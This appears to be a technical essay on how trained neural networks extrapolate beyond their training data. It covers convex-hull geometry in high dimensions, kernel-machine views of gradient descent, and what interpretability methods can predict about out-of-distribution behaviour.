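# How trained models extrapolate in high dimensions, and what interpretability can recover

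## What it means to extrapolate, and what it would mean to understand it

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes an input in the form of numbers (a photograph, a sentence, a list of measurements) and returns an output. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses examples that pair an input with the correct output, and adjusts the parameters until the function comes close to the correct output on each example. Neural networks, the kind of model behind current language and image systems, can have billions of parameters. The standard training method, gradient descent, makes a very long series of small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that most reduces the error.

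We train models to get answers for new inputs, since we already have the answers for the training examples. Those examples don't directly constrain the model's outputs on new inputs, so a function that fits ten million photographs perfectly could logically return anything for the next one. Trained networks mostly do better than that on inputs that resemble their training data, but they are much less dependable on inputs that don't. The question is whether someone who has the finished model can work out in advance what it will do on those inputs. The answer depends a good deal on what "resemble" means and on what would count as working it out.

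### Three meanings of "outside"

A model extrapolates when it gives an output for an input outside the training data. Researchers use "outside" in at least three ways, and a claim true under one can be false under another.

One meaning of extrapolation is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages; for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new input as interpolation if it falls inside the hull of the training inputs or on its edge, and as extrapolation otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already adopted this definition, noting in a footnote that a search of the machine-learning literature had found no definition of either word. Balestriero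 and colleagues point out that many papers also place a model in the "interpolation regime" when its training error is zero, regardless of where new inputs lie. In high dimensions, nearly every new input falls outside the hull, even one from the same source as the training data, so a model with zero training error can still extrapolate in the geometric sense on nearly every input it is used for.

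*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "extrapolation" for test inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the region where that distribution can produce points. The paper separates this from the milder case in which the test data come from the same region in different proportions. The milder case is tractable. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in testing as in training, the average error can grow at most tenfold. Outside the support, no such ratio exists. The paper also singles out a special case, "out-of-combination", where every component of an input has appeared in training but the components have not appeared together. An example is a red circle given to a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles.

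A fresh draw from the training distribution lies in the support but, in high dimensions, almost always outside the hull. A point can also lie in the hull but outside the support. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives an example, comparing 100 small networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their starting parameters. The training inputs take only the values 0 and 1. All 100 networks predict well at those values, but each behaves differently between them, where every point is in the hull and none is in the support.

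In the loosest sense, a model extrapolates when it is applied to data from a different distribution than its training data. Such data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and data from the same distribution are called in-distribution. The new distribution may cover new regions, or it may only change the proportions of familiar cases, as when a hospital's patients are older than those in the training records. When only the proportions change, one can't call any single patient's record OOD, because the change is in the patient population as a whole.

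*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) states that the data identify the average output for each input only on the support, and that predictions elsewhere can be arbitrarily wrong without further assumptions. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) also calls the problem ill-posed without assumptions, and looks for usable ones. If the change between training and test affects only a few pixels, such as the background of a picture, a method can recover the part that stays constant however severe the change is. If the change affects the whole picture, recovery works only when the change is moderate.

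### Features, kernels and two data points

How a model extends past its examples depends on which inputs count as similar, and kernel methods make that choice explicit. A feature is a number computed from the input: the brightness of a pixel, the count of a word, the square of a measurement. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and it equals the dot product of their features (multiply the features pairwise and add up the results). A kernel machine is a model whose output is a weighted sum of kernel similarities between the input and the training examples, with fixed weights. Kernel regression, in its plainest form, picks the weights that fit the examples exactly:

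f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

Here k(x, X) is the row of similarities between the new input x and each training input, K is the square table of similarities among the training inputs, and y is the column of training outputs. The weights are K⁻¹y. The inverse keeps two near-identical examples from counting twice. Many functions built from the same features may fit the data equally well, and this formula gives the one with the smallest norm, as *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) sets out. The norm measures the size of a function in terms of its features, and for the usual kernels a small norm means a smooth function.

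A kernel machine's function can be written as a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w·φ(x), with one weight per feature, or as a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, with one weight per example. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) give both forms in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*. The first shows which properties of the input matter, and the second shows which training examples matter. The two are equally correct, but for a particular model one may be far shorter or far easier to read.

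The smallest useful example of extrapolation has two training points, y = −1 at x = −1 and y = 1 at x = 1. What does the model output at x = 5?

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x−x′)²/2), assigns high similarity to inputs that are close together. The two training inputs have similarity 1 with themselves and e⁻² ≈ 0.135 with each other. Solving for the weights gives −1/(1 − 0.135) ≈ −1.157 for the left example and +1.157 for the right one. At x = 5, the similarity to the right example is about 0.0003 and the similarity to the left one is practically zero, so f(5) ≈ 0.0004. The function passes through both training points and approaches zero beyond them.

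With the linear kernel, xx′, the table K has no inverse because its two rows are the same up to sign. The formula therefore needs the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute that Rangamani and colleagues also use. The weights are −½ and +½, so the function is f(x) = x, and f(5) = 5.

Both functions fit the data perfectly, but they differ by about 5 at x = 5, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. If we are free to choose the kernel, we can get any value at x = 5 and still fit the data perfectly. For any function g with g(−1) = −1 and g(1) = 1, the kernel g(x)g(x′) again gives weights of −½ and +½, and the fitted function is g itself. For example, g(x) = x³ gives an output of 125 at x = 5.

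All of the extrapolation therefore comes from the kernel, or more generally from inductive bias, which is whatever in a model and its training favours some functions that fit the data over others. Real models differ in their inductive bias too. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites work in protein engineering where model classes, from simple parametric ones to deep networks, varied substantially in how well they generalised far from the training distribution.

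The example description is easy to use in the two-point example because anyone can picture the kernel, whether it is a bump that dies away or a straight line. It is much harder to use when the training set holds a few million images and the kernel comes from a network with a billion parameters. (There is a theorem that networks trained by gradient descent are roughly kernel machines of this kind, though its usefulness is disputed.) The output is still a weighted sum of similarities, but its millions of terms partly cancel, and the only way to learn a similarity is to compute it. Running the network on an input shows the output for that input only, after the fact. The formula is complete and exact, but it gives no reason to expect one output over another at an input nobody has tried.

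### Four standards for reasoning about a model

Whether people can reason about such a model depends on their goal, which may be to bound its output, trace the output to training data, explain it in terms of the model's parts, or predict it on unseen inputs. Papers that claim to have made a model understandable have often achieved only one of these.

Bounding means proving that the output, or its error, stays within stated limits. In kernel methods, for example, one can treat the unknown function as random, with the kernel as its covariance (a Gaussian process). Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that the standard deviation that remains at an input after taking the data into account equals the largest error kernel interpolation can make there when the function is instead fixed, with norm 1. For a function of larger norm,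 the worst-case error grows in proportion to the norm.

In the two-point example with the Gaussian kernel, this worst-case error is about 0.59 times the norm at x = 0. At x = 5 it is 1.00 times the norm, which to several decimal places is what it would be with no data. With the linear kernel it is exactly 0 at x = 5, since only one multiple of x passes through the two points. Both bounds are theorems, but they differ because each depends on an assumption about the unknown function that we cannot check with two data points.

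Bounds for larger problems have the same dependence. The usual bound on error under a changed distribution is the error on the training distribution plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) point out in *Into the danger zone* that this bound quickly becomes meaningless. If the training data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the test data fill one with sides of length 1 + δ, the distance grows like δ√d. Lengthening the sides by 1 per cent in 10,000 dimensions therefore adds as much to the distance as doubling the side does in one dimension.

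Their own guarantee avoids this by assuming more about the target, the function the model is supposed to learn. The target must be holomorphic (smooth enough to extend to complex-valued inputs) and must vary more and more gently along its later input coordinates. Given m noise-free examples, the error then shrinks like (m/log⁴m)^(1−1/p) on a box larger than the training region, however the test inputs are distributed inside it. Here p is between 0 and 1 and must be compatible with both the smoothness of the target and the size of the box; at p = ½ the error falls roughly as 1/m. Solutions of many differential equations satisfy such conditions, so the result is important for physical simulation. It is hard to see what comparable conditions would apply to the correct reply to a question in English.

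Netanyahu and colleagues get their guarantee from a different assumption. They rewrite a test input as a training input plus a difference, choosing the pair so that each appears separately in the training data. In the two-point example, 3 is 1 + 2, and 2 is the gap between the two training inputs, but no such pair adds up to 5. Suppose the target is a dot product of features of the difference and features of the training input, and the training data cover enough combinations. Then, if the training error is small enough, the test error is at most the training error times κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴), where κ measures coverage, M bounds the size of the target, and σ measures how far its factors are from being degenerate. This turns an out-of-support problem into an out-of-combination one, which is a real gain when the target factorises this way.

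Tracing, or data attribution, means assigning a prediction to the training examples that produced it. Tracing is exact for a kernel machine, because each example contributes its weight times its similarity to the input. At x = 5, each of the two examples contributes 2.5 to the output of 5 with the linear kernel, and 62.5 to the output of 125 with the cubic kernel. The examples have the same weights and shares in both cases, but the outputs differ by a factor of 25. A person who knew only that both examples contributed equally could not work out the output at x = 5.

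Explaining a model by parts means identifying pieces inside it and showing how they combine to give the output. The linear kernel has only one feature, x, with weight 1, so this explanation is trivial and covers every input. In a neural network, researchers look for circuits, subsets of the network's parts and connections that they claim carry out a particular computation. They test the claim by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part to see what changes in the output. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually computes its output. Researchers establish faithfulness on a particular set of inputs, usually ones much like the training data, and a part that has no effect on those inputs may have a large effect when the model extrapolates.

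Understanding a model could also mean correctly predicting its outputs on inputs nobody has run. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose this as a goal in its own right in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on synthetic tasks where several rules give perfect accuracy in-distribution but diverge on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They could predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on in-distribution data alone. These patterns record how much each position in the input draws on the others. When they ablated the patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. So a prediction can be right even when the obvious causal explanation, that the pattern helps produce the rule, is wrong. These results come from toy tasks. For models in general,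 *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says only that full understanding "may" make OOD behaviour predictable, and describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability.

### Curve fitting or a search for programs

Which standard looks most promising depends partly on what one thinks training produces, and people disagree about that.

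One camp holds the statistics-textbook view that deep learning is function approximation, or curve fitting with a very flexible curve. When a straight line is fitted by least squares, the squared-error rule determines which line comes out, but the line itself doesn't contain that rule. Similarly, a network trained to reduce a loss need not contain anything like the aim of reducing it. This camp therefore looks for explanations of odd behaviour in the training data and the function fitted to them. This view is not necessarily comforting, because a system that accurately learns which actions raise a bank balance will rate fraud highly, since fraud does raise bank balances.

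Critics reply that the word "function" rules out almost nothing, because any program that turns inputs into outputs is a function. Approximating a strong chess player's moves closely enough may require looking ahead in the game. The theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function doesn't help either, because it covers only bounded regions and doesn't describe what happens outside them. In the two-point example, the bump, the line and the cubic all count as function approximation, so the label doesn't help in choosing between their predictions of 0.0004, 5 and 125.

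*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) sets out the rival view at length, proposing that training performs something like a search for simple programs that explain the data. A "program" here is a solution composed of small pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. The underlying ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme from the 1960s that considers every possible program and favours the short ones, but that no computer can run. Furman objects that the curve-fitting picture leads people to expect nothing intelligible inside a network, and that this expectation seems confirmed whether the structure is absent or just hard to find.

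The best example is a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 on a fraction of the possible pairs. At first it got every training pair right but did no better than chance on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped to nearly perfect. Researchers who took it apart found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle, combined the angles with trigonometric identities, and scored each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) at several frequencies k, which is highest at the correct sum. The held-out pairs are out-of-combination, as defined above, because each number occurs in training but the pair does not. Accuracy on these pairs therefore distinguishes a learned program from a lookup table, since only the program extends to them. But the network cannot accept a number larger than 112, so the example can't show what a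 learned program does beyond the range it was learned on.

Furman presents the idea as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that results this clean are very rare and that nobody yet has a formal version of it. Furman suggests they are rare because researchers may be looking at the wrong level, like neuroscientists who try to understand a games console by probing single transistors. That might be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test for now, because messy internals would be expected even if the hypothesis were true.

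Simplicity is also a problematic notion, because the length of a rule doesn't reliably predict whether networks can learn it. For example, a string of bits can be labeled by whether a small hidden subset of them adds up to an odd number, with a little noise in the labels. A very short program can compute this rule, but networks are very bad at learning it from examples once the subset has more than a few bits, and researchers believe that every other method has much the same difficulty. Yet networks do learn to predict the shapes of proteins, for which decades of work had found no short rule.

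## Why almost every new input lies outside the training data

A trained model, whether it is a flexible curve or something closer to a program, has to give good answers on inputs that weren't in its training data. When the data has hundreds of dimensions, these new inputs almost never lie between the training inputs, at least if "between" means inside their convex hull. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't involve neural networks. This undercuts the common explanation that models often do well on new inputs because they only have to fill in gaps between old ones, although new inputs usually do lie between old ones in two or three dimensions.

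### A short proof

Suppose every input is a point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The N training points can be anywhere in the ball, and a new point is drawn uniformly at random from it. Each training point defines a smaller ball whose diameter is the line segment from the centre of the big ball to that point. György Elekes showed in the 1980s that these N smaller balls always cover the convex hull of the training points.

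To see why, note that a point x lies outside the small ball that belongs to training point xᵢ exactly when the dot product x·xᵢ is less than x·x. Suppose x lies outside all N small balls, so every x·xᵢ is less than x·x. If x were in the hull, it would be a weighted average of the training points, and x·x would be the same weighted average of the numbers x·xᵢ. But an average can't be larger than every number in it, so x isn't in the hull.

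Each small ball has a radius of at most ½, and halving the radius of a d-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2^d. The N small balls together therefore take up at most N/2^d of the big ball, which gives

P(new point falls in the hull) ≤ N/2^d

With 10 training points in two dimensions, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With a billion training points in 100 dimensions, it is about 8 × 10⁻²². Raising that bound to even 1 per cent would take about 10²⁸ training points.

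Choosing the training points carefully doesn't help, because the proof holds wherever they are placed. Averaging moves points towards the centre, because their differences partly cancel, but nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, less than 0.003 per cent of the volume of a ball of radius 1 lies within 0.9 of its centre.

The hull of randomly placed training points fills far less of the ball than the bound allows. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, cite Pivovarov's result that the hull starts to fill the ball only when N reaches roughly d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ in 100 dimensions. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) extends this result to a family of related distributions on the ball.

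A cube is a better model of an image, because each pixel has a minimum and maximum brightness. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that the number of points needed to fill a cube grows exponentially with d. For points spread evenly through the cube, it is about 2.139^d, or 10³³ in 100 dimensions. Chakraborti and colleagues proved that symmetric log-concave distributions, a much wider class, also need at least exponentially many points, at a rate that depends on how peaked the distribution is. Real photographs fit none of these descriptions, so results for them have to come from measurement.

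### A misquoted theorem

A 2021 paper by Balestriero and colleagues makes the best-known case for calling all of this extrapolation, using both theory and real images. Its main theorem, credited to Bárány and Füredi (1988), concerns points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N such points supposedly tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller.

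The first half can't be right. In 100 dimensions, 2^(d/2)/d is about 11 trillion. With that many training points, Elekes's bound caps the probability at 9 × 10⁻¹⁸, and doubling or tripling N hardly changes this. The gap widens in higher dimensions.

The 1988 result appears to address a different question, which is whether all N points are corners of their own hull. This fails if any point lies inside the hull of the others. Each point does so with probability at most N/2^d, so the probability that at least one does is at most N²/2^d. At N = 2^(d/2)/d this bound equals 1/d², which explains why an answer to that question would have an exponent of d/2. Balestriero and colleagues describe the corner problem later in the paper and present their theorem as a companion to an earlier result about it.

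The second half of the theorem still holds, since it follows from Elekes's bound, and their argument depends only on that half. Correcting the mistake strengthens their case, because it takes far more training data than they claim for the hull to contain a new point.

### Why a simple underlying structure doesn't help

One objection is that real data don't fill a ball or a cube. Photographs of a mug on a turntable have thousands of pixels each, but the angle of the turntable alone determines them all, so the photographs form a curve that winds through pixel space. Such a curve, or its counterpart with more dimensions, is a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate a point on it. If images in general have a low intrinsic dimension, perhaps new ones fall inside the hull after all.

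Balestriero and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. They drew points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in two to seven dimensions and estimated how often a new point fell in the hull of the others. Laura Ruis, who rebuilt the experiments in a blog post, reads the results as showing that a new point has an even chance of falling in the hull with about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. When they instead put all the data on a one-dimensional curve winding through the same spaces, the number of points needed still rose exponentially with the dimension of the space. Finally, they placed Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space and found that enlarging the surrounding space did not change the number needed.

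So the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. On a circle, for example, one number, the angle, locates any point, but no straight line contains the whole circle, so its smallest flat space is a plane. The hull of training points on the circle is a polygon, and every new point on the circle lies outside that polygon, however many corners it has.

Real images behave the same way. When Balestriero and colleagues cut increasingly large central patches out of images, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially with the number of pixels. They also tested learned features, since a network's last layer works with those rather than with pixels. They used ResNet-18, a standard image network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. It turns each image into 512 features, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random.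 For comparison, they replaced the network with random weighted sums of the pixels.

| Percentage of test images inside the hull | 10 trained features | 20 trained features | 30 trained features | 30 random sums of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 | 0 |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92 | 21 | 0 | 15 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90 | 26 | 1 | 22 |

Using all 512 features could only lower these percentages. If an image is a weighted average of training images in every feature, it is the same weighted average in any 30 of them, so discarding features can move an image into the hull but never out of it. The last column is also a little awkward for the idea that training works by bringing new images inside the hull. On both photograph collections, random sums of pixels kept more test images inside than the trained features did. (The digits went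 the other way, though the 14 per cent has a margin of 12 points.)

### How far outside

Being outside the hull may not matter much. With a thousand evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, every new point on the circle lies outside the polygon formed by the training points, but never by more than about 0.000005. A model probably wouldn't go wrong over that distance. The distance from the hull is what matters for real images.

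Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured this by finding the nearest weighted average of training images for each test image. All the test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, were outside the hull. The farthest one in CIFAR-10 was about 3,500 units away, with each unit being one step on a single pixel's brightness scale of 0 to 255. Yousefzadeh compares this with the widest distance across the hull, 13,621, and calls the extrapolation moderate. That comparison makes the distance look small, because the hull is almost as wide as the greatest possible distance between any two images of this size, about 14,100. The farthest test image is far from the hull when judged against the average distance between two training images, which is 4,838.

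Still, the test images are much closer to the hull than arbitrary points are. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances grew enormously, and they were larger still for random points in pixel space. Training and test photographs clearly share a lot of structure, even though hull membership doesn't reflect it. The workshop abstract *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* therefore reserves "extrapolation" for inputs outside the hull but within the scope of the training data. A liver scan given to a classifier of animals and vehicles is outside that scope, but distance to the hull doesn't clearly separate the two cases.

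The distances look quite different in learned features. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) used the 64 features in a network's last hidden layer to compare each CIFAR-10 test image's distance to the hull with its distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Every test image was again outside the hull, but 78.3 per cent were closer to the hull than to the boundary. The first test image, a cat, was 0.508 from the hull and 2.546 from the boundary.

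Yousefzadeh then moved every test image to the nearest point of the hull. This reduced the network's accuracy from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent in pixel space, but didn't change it in feature space. The training images that made up the nearest hull point also shared the test image's label more often in feature space (78 per cent) than in pixel space (27 per cent).

By the last layer, a new image's features lie only slightly outside the hull of the training features, and this small extrapolation doesn't affect the network's accuracy. The earlier layers have to turn an image well outside the hull in pixel space into features close to those of training images of the right class, and the geometry of the hull doesn't explain how they do it.

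### Is the hull the right test?

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) argues that all these measurements use the wrong coordinates. On the circle, a new point between two training points is outside the hull if we describe it by its position in the plane, but inside if we describe it by its angle. The same could be true of a network's features, since 128 numbers may encode only a handful of underlying variables.

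To look for those variables, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, on the last hidden layer of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. When the classifiers' final layers worked from the reconstruction, a narrow layer of four to eight numbers was enough to keep the original accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that typical networks interpolate after all.

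The compression result is interesting, but the hull result adds little to it. In seven dimensions, about 250 Gaussian points give a new point an even chance of falling in the hull, and these datasets have at least 50,000 training images. Almost any well-spread data would pass the test after compression to so few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can mislead. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. The pictures did not preserve this property, and in many of them corners appeared to lie among their neighbours.

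Both sides' calculations appear to be correct. They disagree because whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data depends on how the inputs are represented. A nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point from outside the hull to inside it without changing the model's output. Hull membership is therefore a poor basis for any claim about what a network is doing.

Whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data is also a poor guide to how hard it is to classify. If every pixel is either pure black or pure white, no image is a weighted average of other images. Changing one pixel of a training image therefore puts it outside the hull, unless the altered image is also in the training set, but a classifier should still give it the same label. Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relationship between a network's accuracy and the share of test images inside the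 hull, once the number of dimensions was fixed. A test image's distance from the training images was a much better predictor of whether the network would classify it correctly.

Closeness to the hull can also mislead. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Yousefzadeh found that standard methods for creating these examples move an image towards the hull in feature space. For one test image, the distance to the hull fell from 0.845 to 0.640, and the network misclassified the altered image as an airplane. The sign of trouble was the image's distance to the decision boundary, which fell from 2.494 to 0.0001.

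A model can be accurate outside the hull of its training examples. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of 100 input numbers plus a constant. Then 101 noise-free examples determine the rule, as long as their inputs don't all lie in one hyperplane, and a linear model fitted to them is exactly right for every input. Yet the probability that a random new point in the ball falls inside the hull of those examples is below 10⁻²⁸. Models can also be unreliable well inside the hull, as were the hundred small networks that agreed at 0 and 1 but not between them.

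Image classifiers correctly label more than 90 per cent of test images, all of which lie outside the hull, so being inside the hull can't explain their success. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion and call for a definition of extrapolation that tracks performance better. Being outside the hull does not by itself make a network's behaviour unpredictable. The bound N/2^d concerns only where the inputs are, so it applies equally to the linear model, whose output we can calculate in advance at any distance, and to a model with erratic outputs.

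A model's behavior outside the hull depends on the model and how it was trained. Yousefzadeh trained a network with 30 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane, using three training procedures. All three versions classified every training point correctly, and their decision boundaries differed only slightly inside the hull. Outside it, the shape of the boundary could vary with the procedure.

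## Whether a trained network is a kernel machine

A kernel machine's extrapolation comes entirely from its kernel. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) argues that neural networks trained by gradient descent work the same way, whatever their architecture. The short calculus derivation is correct, but the weights in the resulting formula change with the input, which is an important difference from an ordinary kernel machine.

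### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

Write f(x) for the network's output at input x, and w for its parameters. The loss L(w) is the average over N training examples of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which measures how far the output on example i is from the correct answer yᵢ. If the step size of gradient descent (the learning rate) shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow:

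dw/dt = −∇L(w)

The output at x changes during training only because the parameters change, so the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L(w)

where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each parameter. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs on the training examples, so its gradient has one term per example: ∇L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). Here ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. For the squared error ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², it is simply the error, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Substituting this in gives

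df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output at x′ also raise it at x, so it measures how much training on one input affects the other. Integrating from the start of training to the end, at time T, gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The final output is the untrained network's output plus a contribution from every training example. To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel, K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel accumulated along training:

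f_T(x) = f₀(x) + (1/N) Σ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ)

The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ over training, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). The weighting depends on the query x, so the coefficient does too. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof, but says the coefficients still play a role similar to example weights in ordinary kernel machines.

If the coefficients may depend on x, every function is a kernel machine. For any kernel K and a training example x₁ whose similarity to every input is nonzero, setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and the other terms to zero gives f(x) exactly. The final form therefore doesn't distinguish trained networks from other functions, and anything we can learn about networks from the theorem is already in the integral before the division.

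### A small network whose kernel moves

Consider a network with four parameters that computes f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. All four parameters start at 0.1. The training inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the target is y = x₁. The derivatives of f with respect to u₁ and v₁ are v₁x₁ and u₁x₁, and the second coordinate works the same way, so the tangent kernel is

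K(x, x′) = (u₁² + v₁²)x₁x₁′ + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂x₂′

The kernel starts with a weight of 0.02 on each coordinate. Under gradient flow with squared error, the product u₁v₁ grows as 1/(1 + 99e^(−2t)), while u₂v₂ shrinks as 1/(100 + 2t). By t = 5 the network computes 0.996x₁ + 0.009x₂, which is nearly right. The kernel's weights are now 1.99 and 0.018, a ratio of about 110, and they approach 2 and 0 if training continues.

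The trained kernel now encodes what the network learned about the task, that only x₁ matters. Suppose we fit kernel regression to a single example, (1, 1) with label 1, and predict the output at (3, −3). The starting kernel gives 0 because it weights both coordinates equally and their contributions cancel. The trained kernel gives 2.95, close to the correct value of 3 under the rule y = x₁.

The coefficients depend on the query here too. At t = 5 the path kernel is 5.40x₁x₁′ + 0.095x₂x₂′, and the training example (1, 1) has a coefficient of 0.17 for the query (1, 0) but 0.46 for the query (0, 1). For (1, 0), the tangent kernel is largest late in training, when the errors are already small. For (0, 1), the kernel stays roughly constant, so the large early errors get more weight.

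At some queries the coefficient doesn't exist. For a query near (1, 56.7), the path kernel between the query and the example (1, −1) is zero, because negative values early in training cancel positive values later. The example still contributes about −0.39 to the output, so no coefficient multiplied by the kernel can equal its contribution.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the query-dependent coefficients difficult to interpret and recommend stopping at the integral. They point out that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, because at each moment of training the change in output is a weighted sum of similarities, with weights −ℓ′ᵢ/N that are the same for every query. A trained network is therefore its starting function plus a long succession of kernel machines, each with a slightly different kernel.

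### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, so the gradient-flow formula is only approximate for an actual network. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that is exact for finite steps and whose coefficients do not depend on the query.

In one step of gradient descent, the parameters jump from one setting to the next, and the examples' gradients at the old setting determine the jump. Bell and colleagues draw a straight line between the two settings and follow the output at x along it. They hold the examples' gradients at their old values, but let the query's gradient vary along the line. The change in output over the step is then exactly

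−ε Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x; along the line) · ∇f(xᵢ; at its start) dt

where ε is the learning rate and the sum covers the training examples. The coefficients −εℓ′ᵢ don't involve x. Adding up all the steps writes the network as an exact sum of one kernel machine per step.

The same photograph has different features as a training example than as a query, so the representation isn't guaranteed to be continuous. The untrained network also has to give the same output for every input, so its last layer is set to zero.

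The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if ℓ′ᵢ stays constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues show that this happens with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. They treat this log-probability as the network's output, so the loss is minus the output and its derivative is always −1. They leave the question open for squared error.

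So a classifier trained this way is a kernel machine with fixed weights. But the weights depend only on the examples' labels and the learning rate, and everything else the network learned is in the kernel. The division between weights and kernel is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on which quantity we call the network's output. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1 if the output is the log-probability, −1.11 if it is the probability (Domingos's choice), and −0.1 if it is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The network and its training are identical in all three cases, but the factor that measures how wrong the network still is on an example moves between the weight and the kernel.

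Bell and colleagues checked the result on points from three clusters in 100 dimensions, and the kernel machine reproduced a small network's outputs to machine precision. On MNIST, a good match required 200 evaluation points along every training step. The match was poor with one point per step, which corresponds to the earlier path-kernel approximation.

In the measured kernels, similarity to a training example did not track distance from it. On the cluster problem, kernel values increased with distance from the training data in most directions, and the uncertainty estimated from the kernel fell. An error estimate based on this kernel would therefore be lowest where there are no data. By contrast, the worst-case error for the Gaussian kernel in the two-point example was largest far from the data.

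Such a kernel also requires a great deal of computation, because it needs the parameters from every training step and the gradient of every example at each step. For a billion parameters, a million examples and 100,000 steps, the gradients contain 10²⁰ numbers.

### Random batches and curvature

Engineers train networks on small random batches of examples, often with optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each parameter. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives versions of Domingos's formula for stochastic gradient descent (the random-batch method) and three common variants, including Adam. The formulas still sum over examples, but the weighting depends on the optimiser. With momentum, the weight on old gradients decays exponentially, and Adam also rescales the directions in which the kernel compares gradients. The formulas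 give the expected output over the random choice of batches, up to an error proportional to the learning rate η, or to √η for Adam. They require smooth networks, which excludes networks that use the popular activation function ReLU, max(0, s).

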